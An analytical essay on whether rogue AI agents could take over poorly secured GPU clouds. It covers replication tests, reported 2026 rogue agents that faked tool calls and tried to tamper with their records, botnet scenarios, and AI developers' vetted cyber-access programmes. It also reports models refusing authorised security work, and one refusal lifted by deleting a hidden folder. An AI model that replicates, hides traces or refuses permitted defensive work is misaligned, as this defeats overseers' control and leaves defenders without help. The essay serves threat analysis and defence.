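AISI tests the skills needed for replication with 11 simplified tasks. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete all the steps in order without being detected.

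Models have since improved at the part they found hard. Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade told models to break into a weak test server and set up a working copy of a model on it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs it didn't refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 managed 33%, though it refused more than half the time. Neither company's models could access their own weights, so they installed Qwen, an open-weight model.

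In one demonstration, a smaller Qwen model copied itself from one machine to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next machine, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

This shows that replication is possible, but under favourable conditions. The researchers told the agents what to do and which machine to attack. They gave each server one simple flaw and left out the defences a real company would have. Success rates also fell along the chain, with the largest Qwen model succeeding in 19% of runs against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. With one try at each, it would get through all three about once in a thousand attempts. A real agent could try again, but each failure would give a defender another chance to notice it.

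Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable from the internet and have a flaw the agent can exploit. Few servers meet all three requirements. A neocloud would be such a good target because an intruder who controlled the software that assigns its machines wouldn't have to find GPU servers one at a time.

The SemiAnalysis audit, which found a cluster where one key opened every machine, suggests that some GPU clouds would fail to stop a rogue agent. But the testers already had tenant accounts, and they demonstrated an attack on one neighbouring tenant, which is much less than control of the whole cluster. No published case shows an AI agent taking over a GPU cloud, or even getting as far as the testers did. The agents in the July incident reached dozens of servers at Hugging Face, but those servers processed datasets,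 and there is no report that the agents tried to run a model on them.

### Whether anybody would notice

Sceptics put most weight on the last condition. GPUs are expensive and scarce, so somebody soon notices when they are taken. At the $2.50 to $4 per GPU-hour implied by Air and colleagues' rental price, 1,000 GPUs rent for $60,000 to $96,000 a day. A tenant using them would see its jobs slow down or stop, and if they were idle, the provider would have 1,000 fewer to rent out. Once the provider understands what has happened, it can cut the power, however clever the agent is.

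The record so far mostly supports the sceptics. AI as Normal Technology argues that the public learned of the rogue agents of 2026 while they were "still far from causing serious harm", and that the agents were incompetent at hiding their traces. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR's study of the four developers found that models probably could not make a rogue deployment highly robust against people actively trying to shut it down.

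People only know about the rogue agents that somebody caught. The July agents also tried to hide. ITWeb reports that about one in five looked into how to tamper with their own records, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts investigators examined contained faked tool calls. The agents left their written reasoning alone, apparently because they believed nobody recorded it, and OpenAI can't count on the next model making the same mistake.

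Detection can also come too late. A takeover leaves signs, such as large file transfers and unusual GPU activity, but Air and colleagues point out that both are routine in a company that runs AI models. Their agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, while the typical company takes 10 days to discover an intruder, according to a 2024 Mandiant figure they cite. An agent whose copies doubled every hour would fill all 125 servers in the illustration in about seven hours.

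A good provider would detect a takeover in much less than 10 days. CoreWeave constantly monitors its GPUs for failures, and a server running work that no customer had ordered ought to stand out. But an intruder who controlled the cluster's management software might be able to falsify the records that staff rely on. The sceptics are probably right that a takeover would be short, though it could last several days at a neocloud that rarely updates its software and has nobody on call at weekends.

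### Amodei's botnet

Amodei warned of something harder to switch off, a persistent botnet that a swarm could use to take over "the entire internet". In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he put this 6–12 months away, or between March and September 2027.

A hijacked GPU cloud can run a very large model, but its owner can shut it off. A botnet is spread over millions of computers whose owners don't know about it, so nobody can shut it all off at once, but hardly any of those computers could run a frontier model. They only need to carry out simple commands, though. The model that sends the commands can run elsewhere, whether on a hijacked cloud, through a stolen account or, as in July, on the developer's own servers.

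IBTimes UK reports that security experts doubt the scenario because the internet is fragmented and a botnet of that size would need enormous resources. This is a good objection to the claim about the "entire internet", but a weaker one to a smaller attack, since an agent that disrupted a few widely used companies could still cause trouble for banks, airlines and hospitals.

If an agent had copies at several providers, its botnet could survive the loss of one. The usual sceptical reply, that somebody will notice the GPUs and turn them off, therefore works only if the agent has nowhere else to run. This gives GPU clouds a reason to warn one another quickly when they find an intruder, and it makes the security of the weakest provider matter to all of them. Amodei's version requires agents to do at scale, and for months, what they have so far done only in tests on weak servers. His date looks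 too early, but models' results in those tests improved so fast between 2025 and 2026 that dismissing it would be rash.

### Other ways to get computing power

Hijacking a neocloud is only one way for an agent to get GPUs, and better security at neoclouds would affect the others unequally.

| Route | What the agent would gain | Main obstacle | What hardening GPU clouds would change |
|---|---|---|---|
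| Hijacked GPU cloud | Thousands of GPUs on a fast network | The provider's defences, and an owner who can cut the power | A lot, especially separate control planes, prompt patching and fewer all-powerful keys |
| Developer's own cluster | GPUs that already hold the weights | The developer's monitoring | Something, if the developer rents the cluster |
| Stolen accounts and keys | Another company's model, or some rented servers, at the victim's expense | Spending limits and the victim's bill | Little, unless the provider flags unusual use |
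| Paid rental | As many servers as it can afford | Money and a plausible identity | Almost nothing |
| Hacked servers elsewhere | Scattered machines | Few have suitable GPUs | Nothing |

The developer's own cluster is probably the easiest place for a rogue agent to start, because the weights and the agent are already there. METR studied this case, which doesn't require anyone to break into a neocloud. When the developer rents the cluster, the provider could act as a second check by comparing the number of busy machines with the number the developer says it is using. Even on bare metal, where the provider can't see what the machines are doing, it can see that they are drawing power.

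Stolen accounts are the most common route for human thieves. The victim can cut off their access, as one company that Wiz followed did after 30 hours of heavy use, according to Infobae. A stolen cloud account that lets a rogue agent rent servers and install its own weights would be more useful to it than a key to somebody else's model, which the company running the model can cancel.

METR worries that rogue agents could pay for their compute. In 2024 it concluded that there were no decisive barriers to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the analysis. METR had at first thought that agents would struggle to get GPUs without legal standing, but decided that they could buy ordinary retail hardware or sign contracts through shell companies. It also estimated that an agent with 5% of the market in business email fraud, where criminals trick companies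 into paying false invoices, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

At the prices above, renting one eight-GPU server costs $175,000 to $280,000 a year, so $200 million would pay for 700 to 1,100 copies of the trillion-parameter model. But 5% is a large share of a market that already has many experienced human criminals, and for months the agent would have to maintain its income and avoid suspicion from the cloud providers it rents from. METR's staff disagreed about whether the weakest agents capable of replicating would ever acquire more than the equivalent of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

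ITWeb is more alarmed, and argues that an agent could already buy everything it needs to support itself. The payment systems, digital wallets and rentable GPUs do exist. AISI's results also suggest that earning money and renting servers is easier for models than installing themselves on a server and remaining there. But nobody has shown an agent completing every step in order, repeatedly, without a mistake that gives it away, which is the hard part.

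Better tenant isolation wouldn't stop a rogue agent that pays for its compute. Requiring providers to check their customers' identities would be more useful. Hardening would still help indirectly by pushing agents from theft towards paid rental, which is slower, costs money and leaves payment records that investigators can follow.

### Theft by people

People who steal computing power already meet two of the four conditions, because they want the GPUs and have plenty of open-weight models to run on them. They only need to get in and stay unnoticed for as long as the theft is profitable.

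Agents are already hijacking other people's AI compute. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that Symantec caught with a fake AI service left open to the internet. The tool looks for unprotected AI models and uses them to plan further break-ins, steal databases and install software that mines cryptocurrency, while the models' owners pay for the computing power. The tool's operators had instructed it to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval, which they called "Skynet" mode.

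That tool is close to the rogue-agent scenario, except that people launched it and profit from it. If its operators were arrested, copies already running might continue for a while. Air and colleagues think self-replicating AI could arise more easily through deliberate release than through an agent acting on its own, since a criminal can supply the motive, the weights and the first server.

In November 2026 an intruder got control of an inference server at NEAR AI, a machine that either sort of attacker would want. The intruder executed code on it through a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program that runs AI models, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026). NEAR AI used confidential computing, but the intruder was inside the protected area and could have read requests as the server processed them. The known losses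 were small and included account details for about 100 users. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) reports that other victims that month included Lightning AI, which rents out GPUs and tools for building models.

AI as Normal Technology argues that the difficulty of making money from a break-in holds back most cybercriminals much more than the difficulty of breaking in. Computing power is unusually easy to sell, as the resale of stolen model access shows, so GPU clouds should expect more thieves even if agents never go rogue again.

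The risk of ordinary theft therefore justifies the cost of patching, separate control planes and limited keys, whether or not Sutskever's prediction is right. His prediction matters for measures that ordinary theft doesn't justify, such as letting an outside body order a whole cluster to shut down, or paying to secure a small neocloud whose customers have nothing worth stealing. Anyone who proposes these measures needs to show that a takeover by agents is reasonably likely, and there is still little evidence that it is.

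### What would settle the question

The clearest proof of a rogue takeover would be a copy of a model running, without anyone's instruction, on GPUs that neither its developer nor any customer had given it. Investigators would have to show that the copy kept working when the developer shut down the original, and that no person was steering it. If an agent took over GPUs merely to finish a task, that would confirm the weaker claim that agents will try to take them over.

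People will need to be strict about what they attribute to rogue AI, because they can easily mistake an ordinary failure for it. After outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated an unnamed contact's belief that superintelligence might be responsible, IBTimes UK reports. He also said he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. The causes turned out to be a router installation, a network short of capacity and a software bug.

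A neocloud could test this before a disaster happens. It could set aside a cluster with its normal software, defences and night staff, cut it off from the internet, and let AISI or METR run a frontier model on it with some of the safeguards switched off. The staff would know that a test might come that month but not when. In some runs, the testers would tell the model to take over the cluster, to measure its ability to do so. In others, they would give it a long task and too few GPUs and see what it did.

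If well-equipped agents failed at most providers, or staff caught them within an hour, the takeover scenario would look remote for that generation of models. If they held a few hundred GPUs until Monday morning, that would answer Sutskever's question by showing that a takeover is feasible. The test would have to be repeated with each new generation, and neoclouds, including some careless ones, would have to volunteer for it.

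## Does help from AI developers work, and on whose terms?

The clusters in the SemiAnalysis audit mostly had known flaws that nobody had repaired, rather than the unnoticed flaws that cyber-capable models are known for finding. To make sure known flaws are repaired, Nanos and colleagues want each provider to have a permanent system of people, scripts and, increasingly, AI for installing updates. They report that the top cloud companies deploy patches with the same system that sets up their new clusters. A provider that builds every cluster by hand has no such system and would still lack one if it had access to Anthropic's Mythos.

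But a model could help build one. It could compare a manufacturer's bulletin with what a cluster is running, write the script that updates the machines, and write a test that fails whenever one tenant can see another's machines. An ordinary model can probably do most of this. In its May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic advises companies to start with secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs, because these help even if a patch arrives late. It admits that the advice isn't new. A neocloud that had followed it would have avoided many of the faults the audit found, without access to a restricted model.

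### Keeping pace with attackers

Defenders may still need the best models because attackers will have them. Cloudflare, which carries roughly a fifth of the web's traffic, makes this argument in *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026). It says a frontier model can find a flaw, link it to others and prove that the attack works in a fraction of the time attackers used to need. Defenders have not gained as much, because they must still test a fix and install it without breaking anything. This supports the audit's complaint about providers that update their software only once a month.

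Attackers have so far shown little sign of rushing to use the flaws that AI finds. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have used two of them. VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws, also looked at 1,061 flaws found by various AI systems and confirmed attacks on 14. That is roughly the rate for flaws in general, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

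These rates aren't very relevant to GPU clouds because they measure how often attackers use newly discovered flaws. A careless neocloud has to worry about attackers who use AI to exploit old ones.

Patching faster also has limits. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) reports that several security teams now aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication. Cloudflare expects many teams to regret this target, because a company whose tests take a day can meet it only by skipping the tests.

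Cloudflare would rather design systems so that one flaw does limited damage. When one of its engineers released a badly configured internal tool, only that tool was exposed, because Cloudflare separately checks each request an employee makes to an internal program. Cloudflare sells the products that do this, so its advice is not neutral, but the audit supports it. Giving each tenant a separate control plane protects against flaws that neither the provider nor its model has found yet.

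### What the programmes have achieved

Nanos and colleagues mostly didn't find the jump in published flaws that they expected to see if the new models were transforming security. In August 2026, the Linux kernel was heading for its highest monthly count since its developers began issuing their own CVE numbers, but the count for June, when excitement about Mythos was perhaps at its peak, was about average. The overall change was not statistically significant.

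The team did find that Glasswing's members published significantly more flaws after the project began than a year earlier, compared with a control group of other organisations. The result held when the team changed how it ran the comparison. The team still had doubts, because members have a reason to publish long lists of fixes, which advertise that they belong to an exclusive group. The team had also run many other tests that found nothing, so this result could be luck. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

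The lack of a wider effect is also hard to interpret. A CVE number takes at least a week to appear and the reviewers are overloaded, so the count may lag behind the discoveries. By November 30, Nanos and colleagues were much more alarmed, writing of "the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity" in a piece whose subtitle includes "Rising CVE Counts". The August figures may therefore already be out of date.

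For a neocloud, in any case, more published flaws mean more updates to install. The number of repairs is a better measure of success.

| Flaws counted | Source of the count | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers by late May 2026 | Anthropic | 530 | 75 |
| All findings in open-source software by November 2 | VulnCheck, from Anthropic's public ledger | 37,966 | 217 |
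| Flaws that Glasswing partners verified, April to July | Anthropic's survey of some partners | At least 129,000 | Fewer than half of those partners gave a figure |
| Flaws in businesses' own code, in three weeks | Anthropic, on its Claude Security tool | Not stated | More than 2,100 |

Anthropic has not yet told maintainers about most of the 37,966 findings, so Patrick Garrity, who compiled VulnCheck's figures, is too harsh in calling the 217 fixes "a staggering failure". Figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) imply that Anthropic had told them about roughly 5,100 distinct flaws, of which the ledger lists about 4% as fixed. The ledger probably omits some fixes too, since Garrity found twice as many CVE numbers as it lists fixes.

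But 4% is still very low. In May, Anthropic pointed out that most of the usual 90 days for repairs had not yet passed. That explanation was weaker by November, because the ledger had gained only 15 fixes in the previous two months. Anthropic's other explanation, that open-source maintainers are overloaded, is more convincing. Some have asked it to report flaws more slowly.

Businesses did better because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. A neocloud can likewise correct its own network keys or dashboards without waiting. But it must wait for someone else to patch a flaw in Kubernetes or Nvidia's drivers, and then it needs the staff to install the patch.

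OpenAI also runs Patch the Planet with the research firm Trail of Bits to help open-source projects fix flaws found in their code. More than 30 projects have joined, including Python and the file-transfer program curl, according to ITPro. OpenAI's security tools had reportedly contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of serious flaws by May, though "contributed to" could mean anything from writing the patch to suggesting where to look.

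### False alarms and linked flaws

A short-staffed provider also has to consider how many findings are wrong. Anthropic reports that outside security firms, and in a few cases its own staff, checked 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated as serious. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be serious. The maintainers of curl rejected a much larger share. By November they had assessed 25 of the 34 reports they received from Anthropic. They rejected 19, and the other six were of low severity.

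The two results come from different stages of the work. For much of its scanning, Anthropic pays experts to check findings before it reports them. Its newer scanning service for open-source projects leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. A neocloud that ran a model on its own systems would also have to check the findings itself, using engineers who could otherwise be installing updates.

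Cloudflare's experience was better, but it has far more security staff than most neoclouds. It used Mythos on more than 50 of its own code repositories and, according to Anthropic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than human testers produce. But Cloudflare wrote on its blog that it tunes its system to report too much, though Mythos's findings were clearer than those of earlier models. In a press release published by Zawya, it called the false alarms "a costly triage burden". Anthropic's and Cloudflare's accounts can both be true if a smaller share of the findings is wrong but there are many more findings to read.

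To cope with the noise, Cloudflare runs about 50 agents at once, each looking for one type of flaw in one part of the code. Another agent, with different instructions, then tries to disprove each finding. Cloudflare estimates that a single agent can usefully cover only about a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line program in one session. A small neocloud is unlikely to build such a system, but Anthropic now offers a ready-made one to qualifying customers.

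The most promising result for GPU clouds is that Mythos combined several minor bugs into a serious attack, then wrote and ran code to prove that it worked. Other models found many of the same bugs but went no further. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, but he offers no evidence there, and Cloudflare had tried several models. He has a stronger case when he objects that Anthropic withholds details and expects people to trust it.

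The worst cluster in the audit was dangerous because several faults combined, so its owner could use a model that recognises such combinations to decide what to repair first. But Cloudflare tested source code, and no one has published a result of this kind for a GPU cloud's settings.

The audit is still the clearest case of help that worked at neoclouds. The testers told each provider how to reproduce a fault, install the fix and check it, and followed up until the provider acted. An AI developer that wants providers to fix faults should probably offer the same kind of follow-up along with a login.

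### When models refuse to help

The leading models refused requests from the audit's testers, who had permission for their work, and from Hugging Face, which was under attack. Both then turned to open-weight models. This solved only part of the testers' problem, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 also refused often, and DeepSeek V4 was more willing but less reliable.

Hugging Face needed AI because the attacking agents kept rebuilding their tools in short-lived environments, which made them hard to trace by hand. Nanos and colleagues name Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused. They also wonder whether Hugging Face was promoting its own business when it praised an open model, since it hosts many open models.

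Developers restrict this work because a program that demonstrates a flaw is equally useful to a server's owner and to an attacker. The model usually receives only the request, which isn't enough to determine which of them wrote it. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing models like Mythos, and gave this as its reason for not releasing them to the public.

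Refusals are also inconsistent. Cloudflare had a version of Mythos without the usual added safeguards, and it still refused some legitimate requests. It once refused to look for flaws in a project, then did so after Cloudflare deleted a hidden folder, though the code it was examining had not changed. A patient attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies, but a company under attack doesn't have time to do that.

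### Checking the user instead of the request

Vetted access is meant to solve this by checking who users are in advance. OpenAI's ordinary models have filters that block most cybersecurity requests, and its Daybreak programme removes many of those filters for approved users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. The Daybreak model GPT-5.6-Cyber handles requests that general models often refuse, as Morris explains in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*.

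In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its existing programme for vetted security staff. The new programme has three levels, which Todd describes.

| Level | Who can apply | What it permits | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Critical infrastructure operators of any size, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reported flaws | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | A few days |
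| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on computer systems, but not ransomware or physical damage | A few weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and bank transfers | The widest range of work | Jointly with the US government |

Anthropic tested the access levels on simulated attacks with many steps. Its public model refused the first request every time. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same number as with no safeguards.

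Defense Access would have suited Hugging Face in July, but the attack would have been over before Anthropic finished its review. A provider therefore has to apply before it needs help. A neocloud that wanted to repeat the audit's attacks between tenants would probably need Red Team Access, and anyone who stole its login would have a very capable hacking tool. Anthropic requires members to let it keep records of their use, partly for this reason.

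The neoclouds that most need help may be the least likely to qualify for it. When Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations into Glasswing in June, it required each to meet conditions, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Requiring conditions is sensible, but it could exclude a company that leaves its management network open.

OpenAI's partner programme can avoid this problem by having an approved security firm use the restricted model on a customer's behalf, so the customer never gets access to it. Depending on the job, OpenAI may require identity checks, an agreed list of systems to test, logs and human supervision. A careless neocloud could get its clusters tested this way without holding a login that somebody might steal.

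### Selling protection from AI

AI developers can also profit from fear of attacks. Nanos and colleagues estimated in November that leading AI developers would earn more than $50 billion from cyber defence in 2027, twice what the whole neocloud industry earned in 2025. They accuse the developers of "creating the disease, and selling the vaccine". They also say that Anthropic's efforts to stop others from copying its models' abilities have led attackers to target neoclouds and inference providers.

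The estimate looks high. Reaching it would take an average of $100 million from each Fortune 500 company, or $25 million from each Global 2000 company. The cited evidence is that the developers already have several deals worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars each. That information comes from the developers' investor relations teams, who want the market to look large, and SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to subscribers. But even a tenth of the estimate would give developers a strong interest in the subject.

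The economist Dean Baker makes a milder version of the charge in The National Memo's *The AI Boom Will Arrive When Everyone Has To Buy New Antivirus*. He suggests that the industry may expect to find its demand in defence against AI attacks, much as the internet created a market for antivirus software.

Anthropic answers that other companies will soon build equally capable models, and that without Glasswing attackers might get them first. In the long run, it expects the same models to make software much safer. OpenAI can cite its $1 billion subsidy for defenders with little money (Mboizi, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, 2026).

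This is a good answer when the flaws were already in the software and somebody would have found them eventually, but a poor one for OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own agents were the danger. OpenAI's subsidy equals only 2% of the revenue that SemiAnalysis expects developers to earn in 2027. It also introduces new customers to a product that OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises as "the defense the AI era demands".

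The developers are the main source of facts about both the threat and the remedy, though none of this shows that they are exaggerating. Counts by outsiders such as VulnCheck help, as does testing by a public body such as AISI. Before signing anything, a neocloud can also run its own trial on one cluster, using SemiAnalysis's free tool, then an ordinary model, and finally the restricted one. It could pay for the restricted model only if that model finds something important that the others missed.

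### What a developer could see

A developer that helps a GPU cloud may learn about rivals that rent from it. With access to the cloud's monitoring system, the developer's staff could probably see what the audit's testers saw at one provider, such as tenants' GPU use and project names. OpenAI, for example, could use this to work out when Anthropic had started a large training run and perhaps how well it was going.

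Even if the developer supplied only a model, it could learn about the provider, which would be sending its settings, its code and a list of its weaknesses to the developer's servers. Under Anthropic's record-keeping rule, some of this information could stay there, where it would be very useful to an intruder. Todd reports that Anthropic plans an option without such records.

A neocloud can reduce these risks by testing an empty cluster set up like its real ones and by removing tenants' names from anything it sends the developer. Its contract can forbid the developer from training on the material or showing it to its own commercial staff. An independent security firm can do the work that requires access to live systems. OpenAI's approved partners include Cisco and Cloudflare, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. The firm would still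 be using OpenAI's model, so tenants' names would have to be removed first.

Neoclouds own plenty of GPUs, so unlike most other companies, they can also run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending any data outside. Nanos and colleagues consider open models weaker than the best closed ones in reasoning and reliability. A model that is a few months behind should still be good enough to compare versions and check network keys.

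### Relying on one developer

A provider that builds its patching around one developer's model could lose access to that model at short notice. Nanos and colleagues write that Anthropic released Mythos in June 2026 and quickly withdrew it. A new version might also refuse requests that the old one accepted, and the subsidised credits will run out.

The risk is greater when the developer is also a major tenant. If Lambda relied on Anthropic's model for its security and the two companies had a contract dispute, Lambda could lose its biggest customer and its main security tool at once. That threat might make Lambda accept worse terms.

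The best protection is to use the model to write scripts and tests that keep working without it. The provider's engineers should understand them well enough to change them. For work that needs a model every day, the provider can keep accounts with two developers and hold an open-weight model in reserve. It should try out the reserve model in advance, so that staff know its weaknesses before an attack.

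### Who answers for a faulty repair

Cloudflare let a model write some of its patches, and a few of them fixed the original bug but broke something else the code depended on. On a GPU cloud, a bad driver update could stop a customer's training run. At the rental prices used earlier, 10,000 idle GPUs cost $600,000 to $960,000 a day, on top of any work the customer loses.

Rushed upgrades can cause trouble even without AI. Nanos and colleagues cite recent failures at the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, and expect more as models write changes faster than anyone can review them.

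If the developer supplied only the model, the provider should be responsible for the repair, because it chose to install the change and could have tested it first. It should not be able to excuse itself to its tenants by blaming the AI. If the developer's engineers made the change themselves, the developer should be responsible for their mistakes, as any contractor would be. In practice, each company will probably try to exclude its liability, which could leave the tenant to bear the whole loss from a repair it did not ask for.

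The provider and the developer should therefore agree on responsibility in writing before anyone touches a live cluster. A named employee of the provider should approve every change. The provider should test each one on a few spare machines, then on a small group of live ones, and keep the old version ready to restore. A second model can look for mistakes in the patch, much as Cloudflare uses a second agent to challenge findings, but it can't replace the trial on real machines. Some flaws will be too dangerous to leave open during a full day of testing. Contracts with tenants should specify which kinds of flaw justify a shorter test and how much warning tenants will get before their machines go down.

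## Who should pay?

A provider can spend too little on security even when its decision makes business sense. It compares the cost of a precaution with what a break-in would cost the provider itself, such as lost rent, repairs and departing customers. Unless a court, a contract or a regulator makes it pay for harm to others, it has no financial reason to count a tenant's losses from stolen data or the damage to a hospital that an intruder attacks from its machines.

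*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) compares insecure computers to air pollution, because the owner doesn't bear the full consequences. It cites the economist Hal Varian's observation in 2000 that a computer owner might well pay $20 for antivirus software to stop a virus from wiping the hard disk, but not to stop it from using the computer to attack Microsoft's website. A hijacked GPU cluster creates the same problem with much more powerful machines.

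Anderson and Moore's best example comes from banking. When an American customer disputed a card transaction, the bank had to give a refund or show that the customer was cheating. British banks mostly got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure, so the customer must be wrong. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, which shows that spending is a poor measure of security. Anderson and Moore think the British banks' staff grew careless because they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. The comparison suggests that companies take more care when they bear the losses, though comparing two countries can't prove it.

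### When the weakest provider matters

When several companies protect a system, its security can depend on the weakest effort, the strongest effort or the sum of all efforts, as Varian (2004) describes in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Anderson and Moore illustrate this with a medieval city. If each family guards a stretch of the wall, the city is only as safe as the laziest family's stretch. If two champions settle the war in single combat, the outcome depends on the city's strongest knight, and in a war of attrition it depends on everyone's combined effort.

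A thief who wants one model's weights from one provider has to get through several layers of defence, so the efforts of the provider, the tenant and their suppliers roughly add up. A single key that opens every machine is an exception, because it lets the thief skip the other layers. An attacker who just wants GPUs can choose any cloud, so the weakest provider matters most. The most capable team's effort matters most in finding flaws in shared software, since one skilled team can find a flaw in Kubernetes and every provider can install the patch.

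In Varian's model, each party chooses how much effort to make. A unit of effort costs it c, and it gains v if the system stays secure. Each extra unit raises the probability of that by P′, which shrinks as effort grows. The party stops when

v × P′ = c

The right amount of security for two parties depends on their combined gain, so parties that decide separately usually do too little. When security depends on the sum of their efforts, the party with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other free-rides. An AI developer that cares a great deal about a cluster could therefore end up doing work that the provider could do for less.

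When security depends on the weakest effort, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of security for everyone, because nobody gains by doing more than that party. Adding parties then makes the system less secure, since any newcomer might make the least effort. This is worrying for an industry that already has more than 100 neoclouds, according to McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves*.

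The weakest-member model doesn't fit GPU clouds perfectly. In the model, every party suffers when the system fails, but a well-run cloud may benefit if attackers go to a careless rival. A provider's size also matters, because an agent that needs 1,000 GPUs has no use for a broker with 50, however badly the broker protects them.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A provider has 10,000 GPUs, which it rents out 80% of the time at $2.50 an hour. Its yearly revenue is

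10,000 × 8,760 hours × 80% × $2.50 = about $175 million

The price is at least realistic. McKinsey shows the list price of Nvidia's H100 falling from $3.00 an hour in 2023 to $2.00 in 2025, and expects the price of the newer B200 to fall from $4.40 to $2.20 over five years.

A security programme would cost the provider $4 million a year. It would pay for automatic patching, separate control planes and staff on call at weekends, and reduce the yearly chance of a serious breach from 10% to 4%. A breach would cost the provider $30 million and everyone else $150 million. The programme's expected yearly savings are therefore

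for the provider: 6% × $30 million = $1.8 million

for everyone, including the provider: 6% × $180 million = $10.8 million

The programme saves $6.8 million more than it costs, but a provider that pays for it alone loses $2.2 million a year, so a manager who answers only to shareholders would turn it down. Yet it costs only 6 cents per rented GPU-hour, just over 2% of the price.

Counting only a sixth of the total loss also weakens the provider in the example against a determined attacker. In another version of Varian's model, the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit has the advantage. The attacker gives up if the defender's ratio is lower, but if the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make its greatest possible effort while the attacker keeps attacking. The provider's ratio is six times as high as it would be if it counted the whole loss, and AI agents are lowering the attacker's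 ratio by making attacks cheaper.

The example assumes that preventing a breach at one provider doesn't cause one elsewhere. But an attacker who only wants GPUs may try another cloud instead. If more than 63% of the prevented breaches moved to other providers and did the same damage there, the programme would cost more than it saved overall. This risk is a good reason to improve security at many providers at once.

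### Four ways to close the gap

Liability, higher prices, a legal mandate or a subsidy could each lead the provider to adopt the programme. The table compares the expected yearly costs, with the provider's position without the programme as the baseline, and shows strict liability and a negligence rule separately.

| Arrangement | Extra cost to the provider | Cost to everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
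| No programme | None | $15 million in losses | $15 million |
| Strict liability | $8.2 million | None | $8.2 million |
| Negligence rule | $2.2 million | $6 million in losses | $8.2 million |
| Legal mandate | $2.2 million | $6 million in losses | $8.2 million |
| Price rise of about 3 cents an hour | None | $6 million in losses, $2.2 million in higher prices | $8.2 million |
| Subsidy from AI developers | None | $6 million in losses, $2.2 million in subsidy | $8.2 million |

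The total is the same whenever the programme goes ahead. The arrangements differ in who pays, and in how likely they are to work.

Liability for part of the harm would be enough. The programme pays for itself once the provider stands to lose about $67 million in a breach, because 6% of that is $4 million. Making the provider pay a quarter of other people's losses would meet that threshold. Full liability would also be just enough if victims could trace only one breach in four to the provider.

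The provider must have $67 million to lose, though. If it would go bankrupt after losing $50 million, the programme saves its owners only $3 million a year, so they would still refuse it. Compulsory insurance could solve this. An insurer covering other people's losses would expect to pay out $9 million a year less with the programme, so it could offer a discount worth far more than the programme costs. But the insurer would have to test the cluster to confirm that the provider was carrying out the programme.

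Higher prices are the simplest solution. Customers as a group would gain from paying the extra 3 cents if they bore at least $37 million of the $150 million loss. But they can't see what they are paying for, and a competitor may still charge $2.50. A provider that raised its price by the full 6 cents would still be worse off than before if its GPUs were in use 79% of the time instead of 80%. Now is a good time to raise prices, because few customers will leave over a few cents while GPUs are scarce. It will be harder when supply catches up.

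A legal mandate makes competitors pay as well, so they can't undercut a provider by spending less on security. It also deals best with attackers who move from one cloud to the next. But lawmakers may require the wrong thing. A provider with 1,000 GPUs that had to buy the same $4 million programme would pay 57 cents per rented hour. Much of the work would probably cost less on a smaller cluster, so the provider would pay less under a rule that set the required result than under one that prescribed the programme.

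An AI developer could pay the missing $2.2 million, or slightly more to give the provider a reason to agree. A tenant that would lose $40 million in a breach gains $2.4 million a year from the programme, so it could sensibly pay the whole subsidy. But if there are five tenants that would each lose $10 million, each gains only $600,000 a year, so none will pay $2.2 million alone, although together they gain $3 million.

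### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

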